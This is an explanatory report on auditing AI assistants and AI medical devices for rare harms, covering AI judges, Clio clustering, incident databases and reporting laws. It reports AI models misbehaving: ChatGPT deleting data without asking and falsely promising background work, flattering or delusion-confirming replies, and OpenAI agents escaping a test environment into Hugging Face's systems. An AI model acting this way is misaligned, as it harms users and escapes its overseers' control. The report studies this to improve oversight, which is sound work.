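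The "AI judges" read conversations without a list of faults to look for. OpenAI uses users' mood only to choose conversations for closer reading, and doesn't train ChatGPT to improve that mood. A model trained to keep people cheerful might well learn to flatter them, as GPT-4o did in April 2025.

One user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro, a small program that runs in a spreadsheet, to delete selected data. The user didn't make clear whether to clear certain cells or remove whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that removed whole rows, without asking which the user meant or suggesting a backup. The user ran it and then reported that all the data was gone. Before that report, a reviewer would have seen a plausible answer to an ordinary request.

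A user lost everything in a spreadsheet after ChatGPT acted without asking a question first. OpenAI classes ChatGPT's failure to ask as a minor violation of its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave. An operator that wants to find severe harm should therefore score the damage to the person separately from the model's misconduct.

The judges also find faults that only show up over a whole conversation. In one conversation, ChatGPT ended eight replies in a row by offering to do the next step instead of doing it. In another, it kept promising to finish work in the background, which it could not do, and the user waited for hours.

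### How good the judges are

Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely as other conversations to break the Model Spec, so worsening mood is a useful but weak sign of a violation. If mood worsens in 5% of conversations, those conversations contain just under 10% of violations, and a search that selects only them misses the rest. Sheahan gives the ratio without the underlying rates, which could be 2% compared with 1%, or 40% compared with 20%.

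OpenAI checked the judges' findings for different models against what it already knew. The judges found that GPT-5 was less warm than GPT-4o but made fewer untrue statements, which matched users' comments and OpenAI's release notes. This is good evidence that the judges notice common differences between models, but it doesn't show how often they miss a rare fault that nobody has described yet.

OpenAI also tested three generations of judges on conversations that human experts had labelled. GPT-5 was better than the older o3, and o3 was better than o1, at both detecting problems and matching the experts' severity scores. Most of the gain in detection came from missing fewer problems. Sheahan concludes that even o1, about a year old at the time, wasn't capable enough for this work.

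The test set contained a larger share of problems than real traffic does, which makes false alarms look less important than they are. If a judge caught 80% of bad conversations and wrongly flagged 5% of good ones, 94% of its flags would be correct if half of all conversations were bad, but only 14% would be correct if one in a hundred were.

### Harm that the user's mood doesn't reveal

A search for worsening moods won't flag a user who enjoys harmful flattery. Sharma and colleagues found signs in 0.048% of Claude conversations, or about 720 in their sample, that the user had adopted a false belief. Most of these users went on believing it and expressed no regret. In another 0.018%, about 270 conversations, users had acted on Claude's guidance in ways that didn't reflect their own values, typically by sending a message it had drafted. They often regretted it at once, with comments such as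 "it wasn't me". A search for worsening moods would have a good chance of finding these 270 conversations but would probably miss most of the 720.

Users' mood may even mislead reviewers. In early results reported by Anthropic, a University of Oxford group that studied Claude conversations in 2026 found that users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed. If ChatGPT's users react the same way, the search will flag many conversations in which the assistant was right to refuse and miss some in which it was warm but wrong.

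The person harmed may also be someone other than the user. One user asked ChatGPT to rewrite increasingly intense pleas for money, including a request for a gift card, in what looked like a romance scam. The judges flagged the conversation only because the pleas mentioned the sender's distress, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch". A scammer whose messages stayed cheerful would have shown no worsening mood, and the person who stood to lose the money wasn't in the conversation.

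The search also excludes people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. If they opt out because they discuss illness, debt or legal trouble with ChatGPT, the search misses some of the conversations where bad advice does the most damage.

Finally, the spreadsheet case was found because the user returned to the same conversation. If the user had thanked ChatGPT, closed the window and discovered the loss the next day, the conversation would have looked successful. A model reading conversations could miss many such harms. According to Anthropic, Stanford researchers found that people handed over consequential tasks, meaning ones that affect others or are hard to undo, in more than half of the Claude conversations they studied.

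### Clio and its minimum group size

Anthropic's tool Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights, groups conversations without first looking for unhappy users. A model summarises each conversation in a sentence or two, leaving out private details. Software turns each summary into a list of 768 numbers representing its meaning, then groups summaries whose numbers are close together. A model names each group after reading 50 summaries from it and 50 from just outside it. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, and a model removes any remaining group whose description contains private information. Analysts see the names, descriptions and sizes of groups, but not the conversations.

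Summarizing conversations and then describing them in groups protects users' privacy well. In a test on 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found information that could identify a person or a small group of people in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final descriptions of conversation groups.

Grouping conversations can also expose abuse that nobody would notice in a single one. Using Clio, Anthropic found many accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules on its own, but investigators concluded that the accounts were being used together to produce spam, and Anthropic removed them.

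Anthropic set the minimum group size to keep Clio from exposing rare topics that might be specific to individuals, but the minimum can also hide harm to a few people. Suppose the operator in the invented example runs Clio on 250,000 of its 20 million weekly conversations, about the number in each study that Anthropic ran for outside researchers in 2026. The sample would contain about 12 of the 1,000 ruined conversations, from about 11 of the 50 people. If the minimum were 20 accounts, Clio would discard those 12 even if it grouped them all together. If the minimum were 100, Clio would discard all 1,000 even after processing all 20 million conversations, because they came from only 50 people.

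Ruined conversations would probably not form a group of their own. Clio usually groups conversations by topic, so a ruined conversation about tax would join the other conversations about tax. That group might easily be large enough to keep, but the model that names it has instructions to describe most of its members rather than one or two, so the description wouldn't mention the fault. The fault would be diluted as it is in an average, and lowering the minimum group size wouldn't fix this.

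The operator could instead have the model state what went wrong in each conversation, then group the answers. But Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if researchers ask Claude to criticize every conversation, it will produce a criticism even where the assistant behaved well. The results then overstate how often and how badly things go wrong. Anthropic recommends allowing the answer "nothing notable", or using a separate classifier to select conversations first.

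Anthropic plans to raise the minimum substantially in future studies. Privacy testers at Imperial College London had linked one group to a popular open-source project, although they couldn't identify any users. A higher minimum makes sense for data the company publishes, but it also raises the number of people a fault must affect before outside researchers can see it.

Anthropic already runs Clio without the minimum for its own safety work, and a small number of authorised staff can trace those results to individual accounts. Tamkin and colleagues describe this exception as a way to find and act against users who break the rules. An operator could use the same arrangement, with the same limits on access, to find users whom its assistant is harming.

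Safety runs have also revealed errors in Anthropic's classifiers. A model rated how concerning the conversations in a random sample were, and staff looked for groups where its ratings differed from the classifiers' results. The classifiers had often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit material, and had wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. But Tamkin and colleagues caution that Clio can't prove that a harm is absent or find a single case of extreme misuse.

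### Grading 1.5 million conversations for lost independence

Sharma and colleagues looked for distorted beliefs, value judgements and actions, which they call disempowerment. They randomly sampled 1,499,397 Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model removed conversations of little relevance, such as purely technical work, which left 110,233. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on three scales.

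| What the conversation could distort | Example of mild | Example of severe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beliefs about reality | Claude leaves a wrong statistic uncorrected | Claude confirms a delusion |
| Value judgements | The user occasionally asks for Claude's opinion on values | The user relies on Claude for moral judgements in general |
| Actions | The user asks whether to send a message now | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

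On every scale, between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations received a severe rating. The most common severe rating was for distortion of beliefs, given to about 1,100 conversations in the sample. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of them daily. The ratings measure the potential for harm, since a transcript seldom shows what the person went on to believe or do. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis.

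The study used Clio to count these conversations and describe what happened in them. In one group, users believed that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. Claude told them they were right, often over 30 to 50 exchanges or more, and treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof. Developers couldn't have identified this behaviour from the rate alone, but with the description they can test a new model for it.

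The ratings had only a small check. One person labelled 50 conversations on the three scales and four related ones, which gave 350 ratings. Claude Opus 4.5 matched 74% of these exactly and came within one level on 96%. With only one human labeller, nobody can tell how many of the mismatches were the model's mistakes and how many were reasonable disagreements, like those between doctors over avoidable deaths.

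Fifty conversations are also too few to measure false alarms. Even if all 50 had been harmless and the model had rated none of them severe, the false alarm rate could still have been as high as 6% by the rule of three. The model rated only about 1% of the conversations that passed the first screening severe for distorted beliefs, so the check can't rule out that many of those ratings were wrong. The first screening causes errors in the other direction, since in a separate test it discarded nearly 12% of the conversations that the stronger model would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

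The published confidence intervals account for neither problem. The 95% interval for adopted false beliefs, 0.045% to 0.052%, is narrow but reflects only sampling error. Grading all of Claude's traffic would narrow it further without bringing it closer to the true rate. Sharma and colleagues say that their figures aren't high-precision estimates.

### What remains after a model has read everything

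For some harms, having an AI model read every conversation would nearly solve the operator's problem. Suppose the model reads all 20 million conversations in the invented week, catches 80% of the ruined ones and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. It would flag about 20,800 conversations, which 43 full-time reviewers could read. If the reviewers started with the users who had the most flags, they would soon reach the 50 harmed people, who would average 16 flags each.

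This works only if the operator can connect the findings to accounts, which Clio's ordinary runs are designed to prevent. The judge must also recognise the fault. If the fault is warm, confident, bad advice, a judge that rates such advice as good may pass all 1,000 conversations, and reading more of them won't help. The risk is greater when the judge and the assistant come from the same company, because they may make the same errors.

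The transcript often lacks facts that an AI judge needs to assess a conversation. For example, some people who say that a former partner is stalking them are right. A judge that treats every such fear as a delusion will mark good support as harmful, while one that accepts every such claim as true will miss the cases that Sharma and colleagues found. A human reviewer with only the transcript would have the same difficulty, but could at least contact the user.

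Anthropic acknowledges that errors in its research tool are hard to catch, and therefore to correct, because privacy rules prevent anyone from reading the underlying conversations. The outside researchers tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could check the answers. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude traffic, which contains less casual and creative use. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected that bad wording had distorted them.

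Companies still have reasons not to read every conversation closely. OpenAI has introduced a method called LASER, which combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to select the data most worth evaluating. This saves effort, but any conversation wrongly left out won't get a careful reading.

Someone must then act on the failures these models find, because ordinary training may not correct them. Sharma and colleagues tested a scoring model of the kind Anthropic uses to train Claude. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies and had the scoring model pick the best of up to 32 answers to each. The share of its picks that were disempowering barely changed as the number of answers increased. To reduce such answers, developers would have to penalize them in training.

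That would protect future users, but not the people in the conversations already graded. Sheahan suggests using the judges' findings to improve the Model Spec, direct safety research and escalate cases where appropriate. Immediate advice on recovering the data would have helped the user with the empty spreadsheet, but OpenAI's judges analyse conversations only afterwards.

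## What incident reports about AI reveal and leave out

Only the company that runs an assistant can have models read its users' conversations. Regulators, researchers and hospitals rely mostly on report-driven review, which starts from complaints and incident reports. Such reports on AI medical devices go back more than a decade.

### Reports about AI medical devices

American manufacturers must tell the FDA about any death or serious injury that a medical device may have caused, and about any malfunction that would probably cause one if it happened again. Importers and hospitals have reporting duties too. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE.

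Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, found 943 reports about AI devices between 2010 and 2023. Two products accounted for 63% of them. One is a bioMérieux machine that identifies microbes in laboratory samples (319 reports), and the other is a DarioHealth blood glucose meter that works with a phone app (275 reports). Four types of device accounted for 82%. (Babic and colleagues also write that fewer than five devices produced over 98% of the reports, but their own table contradicts this.)

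These counts don't show that the two products are dangerous. MAUDE has no figures for how often people use each device, and the two manufacturers may be more careful about reporting. Some of the DarioHealth reports describe a user's mistake, such as using an expired test cartridge. The WAVE Clinical Platform, which lets hospital staff monitor patients remotely, had only two reports. In both cases, it failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. No patient was severely harmed, but the same failure could kill someone. A reviewer who started with the products that had the most reports would reach the WAVE reports near the end.

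The categories in MAUDE can also mislead. The database lists two deaths, both of DarioHealth users whose spouses reported the deaths to the company. One death was unrelated to the meter, and nothing suggested that the meter contributed to the other. An "injury" report describes a patient who got a negative result from HeartFlow's heart analysis and later developed serious chest pain. The company found that one of its analysts, not the software, had made the mistake. Readers can recognize a misleading category only when the report has enough detail, and many reports don't. The date of the event was missing from 32% of the reports, and the location was missing from all of them.

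Two later studies compared adverse event reports with recalls. In one, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) linked 489 adverse events, including 30 injuries and one death, to 36 of 691 AI devices. Manufacturers had recalled 40 of the devices, some of them repeatedly, for a total of 113 recalls. One program could show a different patient's images when a doctor compared scans. Of the devices with adverse event reports, 39% had been recalled, against 4% of the others, so the reports do contain useful warnings. But 26 of the 40 recalled devices had no adverse event linked to them.

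Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, also searched safety notices from regulators in 18 European countries. Of 903 AI devices, 826 had no report in either source, including 22 of the 43 that manufacturers had recalled. Some of these recalls may have followed a manufacturer's own tests, before anyone was hurt, and matching reports to devices by name can miss some reports. Still, a regulator that waited for reports would have had no warning of problems with half of the recalled devices.

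Ren and colleagues also estimated that devices with reported usage problems were about three times as likely to be recalled. The 95% interval, from 0.97 to 10.7, just includes 1, which would mean no difference.

### Failures that one patient cannot reveal

A MAUDE report has to describe an event, and the event has to be a malfunction, an injury or a death. Babic and colleagues list several kinds of algorithm failure that don't fit:

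- The relationship between patients' characteristics and their illnesses changes, or differs in a new hospital, so the model's predictions get worse ("concept drift").
- The mix of patients changes, for example from obese younger men to thinner older men ("covariate shift").
- Two patients who are alike in every medically relevant way get very different results.
- The model makes more errors for one sex, age group or ethnic group.
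- Doctors find a tool useless and ignore it, which nobody thinks of as a malfunction.

A clinician who sees one patient may have no way of noticing that a device is faulty. Suppose the device gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. The estimate may still be right, because one in five patients given that estimate should be healthy. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that gives 80% to each of 100 patients, of whom only 30 have the disease. This fault is obvious only from the full set of results.

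A doctor who kept count would probably notice an error that large after about ten patients. A smaller error would take much longer to notice. If only 70% of patients with an 80% score had the disease, the doctor would need results from about 140 such patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test.

Bias against a small group is even harder to notice. Suppose a model misses 10% of cases of a disease in most patients but 20% in a minority that makes up a tenth of patients. A doctor who sees 20 people with the disease each year will see two from the minority. The model will miss one of the doctor's minority patients every two and a half years, instead of one every five years without the bias. No doctor could recognise that as a pattern. If 500 such doctors pooled a year's results, they would find about 200 missed cases among 1,000 minority patients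 instead of the expected 100, a difference far too large to be chance.

*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites a case of drift in a model used throughout the Veterans Health Administration, the American health service for former soldiers. Over time the model produced more false positives, and a positive result became less likely to be correct. An individual doctor who saw a few extra false alarms would attribute them to chance.

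For these failures, monitoring metrics works better than reading cases, if someone records each patient's true diagnosis and group. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers report to the FDA every three months on changes in their training data, the patients who use the device, and its performance. They also suggest that manufacturers compare pairs of similar patients to check that the results are consistent.

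### How the AI Incident Database gathers cases

The AI Incident Database, where CSET found its six mechanisms of harm, covers all kinds of AI. Members of the public submit incidents, and most entries are based on published accounts. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, counted 1,200 incidents and 5,300 accompanying reports in October 2025. The OECD's AI incident monitor collects news stories automatically.

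Because incident databases rely on the news, they favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English over slow or widespread harm, and one entry can represent one victim or many thousands. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* found two entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024, and 12 for 2025, in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Using a language model to read the entries, the paper estimated that they covered two harmful cases in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries, one of which was based on OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking.

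The OECD monitor had 77 matching entries for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories about chatbots, three individual cases remained.

### A comparison with mandatory crash reports

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check a news-based database against fuller records. Companies that test them on public roads in California must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days, and must report each year how many miles the cars drove. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with 75 self-driving incidents from the AI Incident Database.

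The researchers used six phases, borrowed from epidemic monitoring, which run from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". They used a fixed rule to assign each month to a phase, based on the level of incidents and whether it was rising or falling. They applied the rule separately to the two sources for the 85 months that both covered.

The sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, and chance alone would have produced 9.7%. The agreement beyond chance is therefore

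$$\kappa = \frac{0.153 - 0.097}{1 - 0.097} \approx 0.062,$$

far below the 0.45 for doctors who judged whether a hospital death was avoidable. Allowing for delays in news coverage didn't help much. The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.12, and it was never higher than 0.20 when the researchers shifted one series by up to six months.

Much of the disagreement arose because the database had no self-driving incidents in 46 of the 85 months. The rule classed those months as "no evidenced occurrence", a phase it never assigned from the mandatory reports. In the other 39 months, the sources still agreed only weakly, matching in 13 (33%) when chance would have produced about 21%.

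The comparison shows that the database can't track how often self-driving cars crash, but not that it misses the worst crashes. Most collisions are too minor to make the news, while a fatal one almost certainly would. A database that is fairly complete for fatal accidents could therefore still get a kappa near zero on this test.

Abraham and colleagues then read the entries instead of counting them, leaving out Tesla's cars because a human driver supervises them. They identified three turning points: the first incident with a Waymo car in February 2016, the arrival of its competitor Cruise in June 2022, and an accident in October 2023 that led Cruise to leave the market. Some of these matched important changes in the mandatory data that the rule had not detected in the database. But the researchers already knew the industry's history, which made the turning points easier to identify than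 they would be for a new technology.

### The missing denominator

California's mileage figures make it possible to calculate a rate of self-driving incidents, which is needed to judge whether the cars are getting safer. The monthly number of incidents in the database stayed about level between late 2020 and late 2024, while the number per million miles appeared to fall, though the fall could be due to chance (p = 0.27).

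For most AI products, no one publishes such a figure. *A pragmatic classification framework* had to build one for its study of chatbots and self-harm in the United States.

| Estimate for the United States | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations in which users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Of these, conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it | 2.4 million | 4 million |
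| Share that went wrong | 60% | 33% |

Entries in the AI Incident Database increased sixfold, from two to 12, while the estimated number of harmful conversations rose only 1.7 times.

The estimates are rough. They assume that every chatbot has the same share of users with signs of suicidal planning as OpenAI reported for ChatGPT. They also take failure rates from OpenAI's tests, which used deliberately difficult conversations, so the estimate of millions of harmful conversations is probably too high. The trend is more believable because the same exaggeration affects both years, but a simulation of the uncertainty gave only a 59% probability that use had grown while harm per use had fallen.

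The rate of harm also depends on the denominator. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) describes three possible denominators for hospitals: every output of a model, every decision in which a clinician responds to an AI recommendation, and every patient encounter in which an AI system is active. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 admissions that involve AI, with 3,000 recommendations, 200,000 model outputs and six harmed patients. The rate of harm is about 1 in 167 admissions, 1 in 500 recommendations or 1 in 33,000 outputs. If the software recalculates its risk scores twice as often, the rate per output halves even though the same number of patients are harmed.

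Researchers can measure the rate of harm by reviewing every case in a defined group, whether or not anyone has complained. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe such a review of a language model that advised clinicians in 16 Kenyan clinics. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 patient visits (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations ended up in the final notes. The model also removed an existing risk in 118 visits. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure and no serious adverse event related to the model. If half of those patients had clinicians who used the model, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 6 such events per 10,000 patients.

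### Letting anyone report, and pooling the reports

Dai and colleagues propose "aggregated individual reporting", which depends less on the news. Anyone affected by a particular AI system can report a bad experience, and an organisation pools the reports to look for patterns. The idea comes partly from VAERS, the US system for reporting adverse events after vaccination. They know of no comparable public system in widespread use for AI.

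Each scheme covers one named system, such as ChatGPT or a bank's loan algorithm. This is the main difference from the AI Incident Database. A hundred reports about a hundred unrelated products can't show what is wrong with any of them. People other than the system's users may also report. For a chatbot, they could include relatives and friends, like the friend who found Sophie Rottenberg's conversations after her death. For a loan algorithm, they would be the applicants, who never use the software.

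The organisation running a reporting scheme decides in advance what result would make it act. It may want to find one known type of harm as early as possible, or to group free-text reports and look for patterns. The action depends on who runs the scheme. OpenAI could withdraw a faulty model, a hospital could change its rules for using a product, and a charity could go to the press or to court.

Suppose a charity collects reports of unfair treatment by a bank's loan algorithm. One ethnic group makes up 10% of applicants, so it would be expected to send about 20 of the first 200 reports, but it sends 60. The excess may reflect discrimination, or members of the group may be more likely to report the same experience. If they are twice as likely to report, the charity should expect about 36 reports without discrimination, and 60 is still far more than chance would explain. If they are four times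 as likely, it should expect about 62, and the 60 reports are no longer evidence of discrimination. One method that Dai and colleagues describe therefore starts with an explicit assumption about how much reporting rates can differ between groups.

The test also has to allow for repeated checks. If the charity applied an ordinary 5% test to each week's new reports, it would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Sequential tests keep the overall risk at 5% however often the charity checks the data.

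### Finding harms that nobody expected

Developers can only test for problems they have thought of, so users, who bring their own knowledge and circumstances, can find others. When OpenAI released a flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, social media users posted examples of ChatGPT endorsing conspiracy theories or encouraging them to stop taking medication. Dai and colleagues suggest that likes and reposts crudely pooled these reports by showing OpenAI that many people had the same problem.

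That worked because the flattery was common and often funny. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed spiritual delusions during weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. These accounts led to articles in major publications but no comparably quick response from OpenAI. The main reason may be that delusions are harder to fix than a bad update. Dai and colleagues think it also mattered that the stories reached the public one at a time.

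They also mention two projects in which pooled data had an effect. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, asked volunteers to report YouTube videos they regretted watching. It found that YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of them, and that people who didn't speak English fared worst. FairFare collects pay data from drivers for ride-hailing apps, and its results contributed to new legislation. Both projects set out to measure something their organisers already suspected, so they are better evidence that pooled data can have an effect than that it can reveal unforeseen harms. The posts about GPT-4o are more direct evidence that users' reports can reveal such harms, but nobody had organised them.

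In the invented example, the scheme would have a reasonable chance of finding the 50 people whose conversations all fail. Even if 94% of them reported nothing, which is the median figure for drug reactions, there would be a 95% chance of at least one report and a 58% chance of at least three. Someone would then have to notice that those three reports were related, among all the complaints about ordinary failures. If the fault was bad advice given warmly and confidently, the users might not know they had anything to report.

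### False reports, unequal access and control

People can file false reports. In the loan example, about 44 of them would be enough to create the whole excess. People already organise campaigns of bad reviews against products and businesses, and Dai and colleagues accept that the same could happen here. Whoever runs the reporting system can check a sample of the reports or ask for a transcript of the conversation. But only the company that runs the chatbot can confirm that a transcript is genuine, and asking for evidence will put off some people with real complaints.

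Access is another problem, since some people won't know the scheme exists and others won't have the time, language or confidence to use it. If the people most at risk report least, pooled data will make them look safer than everyone else. Researchers can estimate differences in reporting rates for complaints to city authorities, but nobody has yet tested how well their methods would work for AI. Dai and colleagues say that answering such questions requires a real scheme.

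It is also unclear who should run a reporting scheme. An AI company knows when it changed its product and how many people use it, so it can calculate rates and correct faults quickly. But it can also define the scheme narrowly, ignore the results or keep them secret. An outside body has more reason to publish, but it usually doesn't know how many people use the product and can't change it. YouTube never said whether it had changed its algorithm because of Mozilla's study. Foundations also pay for many outside projects, and their support may end. UberCheats, a browser extension that tested whether Uber was underpaying its couriers, no longer exists.

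A regulator could require companies to hand over user numbers and respond to the findings. But it would still have to look at the reports together, instead of handling each one separately as the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau does.

### What the law requires companies to report

As of December 2026, a serious injury to one person meets some legal thresholds for reporting but not others.

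| Rule | Start of the reporting duty | Does one person's serious injury count? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products | Yes |
| EU AI Act, largest general-purpose models | Already applies | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Already applies | Only if it results from a security breach involving the model or from loss of control over it |
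| New York's RAISE Act | 2027 | Not if it results from ordinary use |
| FDA rules for medical devices | Already apply | Yes |

The EU's AI Act counts an incident as serious if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to the death of even one person or serious harm to their health. The Act also counts serious damage to property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights. *A pragmatic classification framework* objects that the definition still leaves out many harms that most people would call serious.

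The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, which were due to begin in August 2026 and include incident reporting, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, from Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU did not delay the reporting duties for the largest general-purpose models, according to the National Law Review. A company such as OpenAI may therefore already have to report a serious injury to a user if its model led to the injury. However, the company first has to learn about the injury, and if it disputes the cause, as OpenAI does in Adam Raine's case, it may conclude that it has nothing to report.

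California's SB 53 applies only to developers of the most advanced models. They must report an injury to one person if it results from theft of a model, tampering with it, or loss of control over it. Otherwise, they must report harm only if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A chatbot that encourages one user's suicide would fall outside this definition.

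Even a major security failure can fall below California's threshold for reporting AI incidents. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Californian officials said the law did not require a report, while OpenAI notified the EU authorities.

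New York's RAISE Act also applies only to leading developers. It covers catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control, and its reporting rules start in 2027. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) criticize the law for defining its scope by the money and computing power used to train a model. They would consider how independently an AI system acts, what tools it has and where people use it. A model that is cheap to train but gives medical advice could do serious harm without being covered by the law.

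Voluntary federal guidance from October 2026 is broader in one respect. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, it covers near misses and any significant action an AI agent takes without instruction and in breach of its operator's controls, even if the action affects nobody outside the company. The guidance would probably apply to an Anthropic model that submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a real government website during tests, although officials processed none of them. It would not apply to a chatbot that stays within its operator's controls and gives one person dangerous advice.

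Authorities may also fail to combine the reports they do receive. *A pragmatic classification framework* notes that reports under the EU's law go to different bodies, which have no duty to pool or publish them. If the same product harmed one person in each of three countries, each country's regulator could investigate without knowing about the other two cases. A 2026 amendment should reduce this risk for some products. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the EU's AI Office will receive serious incident reports and become the sole supervisor of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The office could then look for patterns in the reports about such a system, even if it never published them.

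## Which combination of audits finds harm to a few people

A regulator that pooled every report would still see only the harms that somebody had noticed and reported. The earlier cases show other ways to find harms.

| Case | Summary figures | Individual cases | First warning | What made someone act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mid Staffordshire | 27% more deaths than expected | Untrained receptionists assessing emergencies | Figures | Repeated mortality alerts |
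| Harold Shipman | Far too many deaths for one doctor | Each death looked natural | Figures (a rough count) | A neighbouring doctor's warning, though police found too little at first |
| Janssen vaccine | Mostly mild side effects | Six patients with clots in an unusual place and low platelets | Cases | A combination almost unknown in unvaccinated people |
| Meta's account bans | 0.8% of closed EU accounts restored | Innocent people accused of child exploitation | Cases | Journalists' questions |
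| GPT-4o update | Good test scores and user ratings | Flattery and support for bad ideas | Testers' unease | Users' reactions after launch |
| ChatGPT users in distress | 0.15% of weekly users with signs of suicidal planning | Weeks or months of conversation about suicide or a delusion | Cases | Accounts of severe effects on users |

The harm showed up first in aggregate figures when it was concentrated in one hospital or on one doctor's list, and in individual cases when a few victims were scattered among millions of people. An early warning wasn't always enough, since Mid Staffordshire's managers blamed the way the data was coded and OpenAI released its update despite the testers' unease.

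An operator can build a classifier or a metric only for a harm that someone has foreseen. Meta knew that its tools could ban innocent people, so it could have tracked how often that happened under each rule. But nobody was counting cases of blood clots with low platelet counts until doctors described the first patients.

Complaints depend on victims knowing that something is wrong. A banned user knows at once, but Allan Brooks took nearly a month to realise that ChatGPT had misled him, and the patients Shipman killed could never complain. Harms also differ in how many records a reviewer needs to detect them. A reviewer can recognise from one conversation that code deleted a user's data, but no single death certificate would have exposed Shipman.

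### Several methods tested on the same patients

*To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported* (Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues, 2011) compared methods of detecting harm in hospitals. Reviewers had found 498 adverse events in 5,375 patient records from 14 Dutch hospitals. The study looked for the same events in staff incident reports and in patients' complaints and legal claims, and found only 18 of them (3.6%). Staff had reported ten and patients nine, with one event reported by both.

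Staff had filed 353 reports about the patients in the sample, and 3% of those reports matched an adverse event. Patients or relatives had filed 69 complaints and claims, and about 16% of those did. The numbers are small, but a hospital short of time should probably read the complaints and claims first.

Each source also misses some kinds of problems. In *A Comprehensive Overview of Medical Error in Hospitals*, problems with diagnosis or assessment made up 16% of the findings when reviewers read the charts of patients who had died, but only 0.8% of incident reports. A manager who read only the incident reports might think the hospital's doctors rarely got a diagnosis wrong.

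Triggers find much more harm than voluntary reports, though how much they find depends on their design. *Active monitoring of antifungal adverse events in hospitalized patients* describes a set of 21 triggers that detected adverse drug events at 37 times the rate of one hospital's voluntary reporting. At one of their hospitals, Classen and colleagues also tried an automated search that used many more discharge codes. It caught 46.6% of harmed patients, against 5.8% for the standard indicators, but it also wrongly flagged 9.9% of unharmed patients, against 1.5%. For severe harm, the extra false alarms are probably worth accepting if someone has time to read the additional records.

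*Mix of methods is needed to identify adverse events in general practice* (Wetzels, Wolters and colleagues, 2008) compared five methods in two practices and found 68 events, none of which was found by more than one method. It concludes that practices need a mix of methods. That may be right, but the lack of overlap is weak evidence for it. One method was to read the records of 150 of the 4,095 patients who had visited. Even a perfect reading had a 47% chance of finding none of the 20 events that the doctors reported. The patient survey, which found the most events, was anonymous, so its answers must have been hard to match with events found by other methods.

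### A weekly plan for the invented example

Suppose that each week the operator reads 1,000 flagged conversations, 1,000 random ones and every complaint. If one ordinary failure in 200 leads to a complaint, the operator will receive about 1,000 complaints. At five minutes per case, it needs just over six full-time reviewers.

The table gives the chance that each kind of reading includes at least one case of the fault, first for the original fault with 50 victims and then for one that ruins every conversation for only five people. The assumed complaint rate is 6% of victims, which fits the under-reporting of drug reactions and the share of adverse events that Rutberg and colleagues found in their hospital's reporting system. The classifier is the same as before, with 80% sensitivity and a false alarm rate of 0.5%.

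| What the reviewers read | 50 people harmed | 5 people harmed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every complaint | 95% | 27% |
| 1,000 flagged conversations | over 99.9% | 55% |
| 1,000 random conversations | 5% | 0.5% |

With 50 victims, either the complaints or the flags would probably be enough. With five victims, all three audits together have a 67% chance of including a case in a given week. If the fault lasts four weeks, the chance rises to 97%, even if nobody complains after the first week, because the classifier flags new conversations every week.

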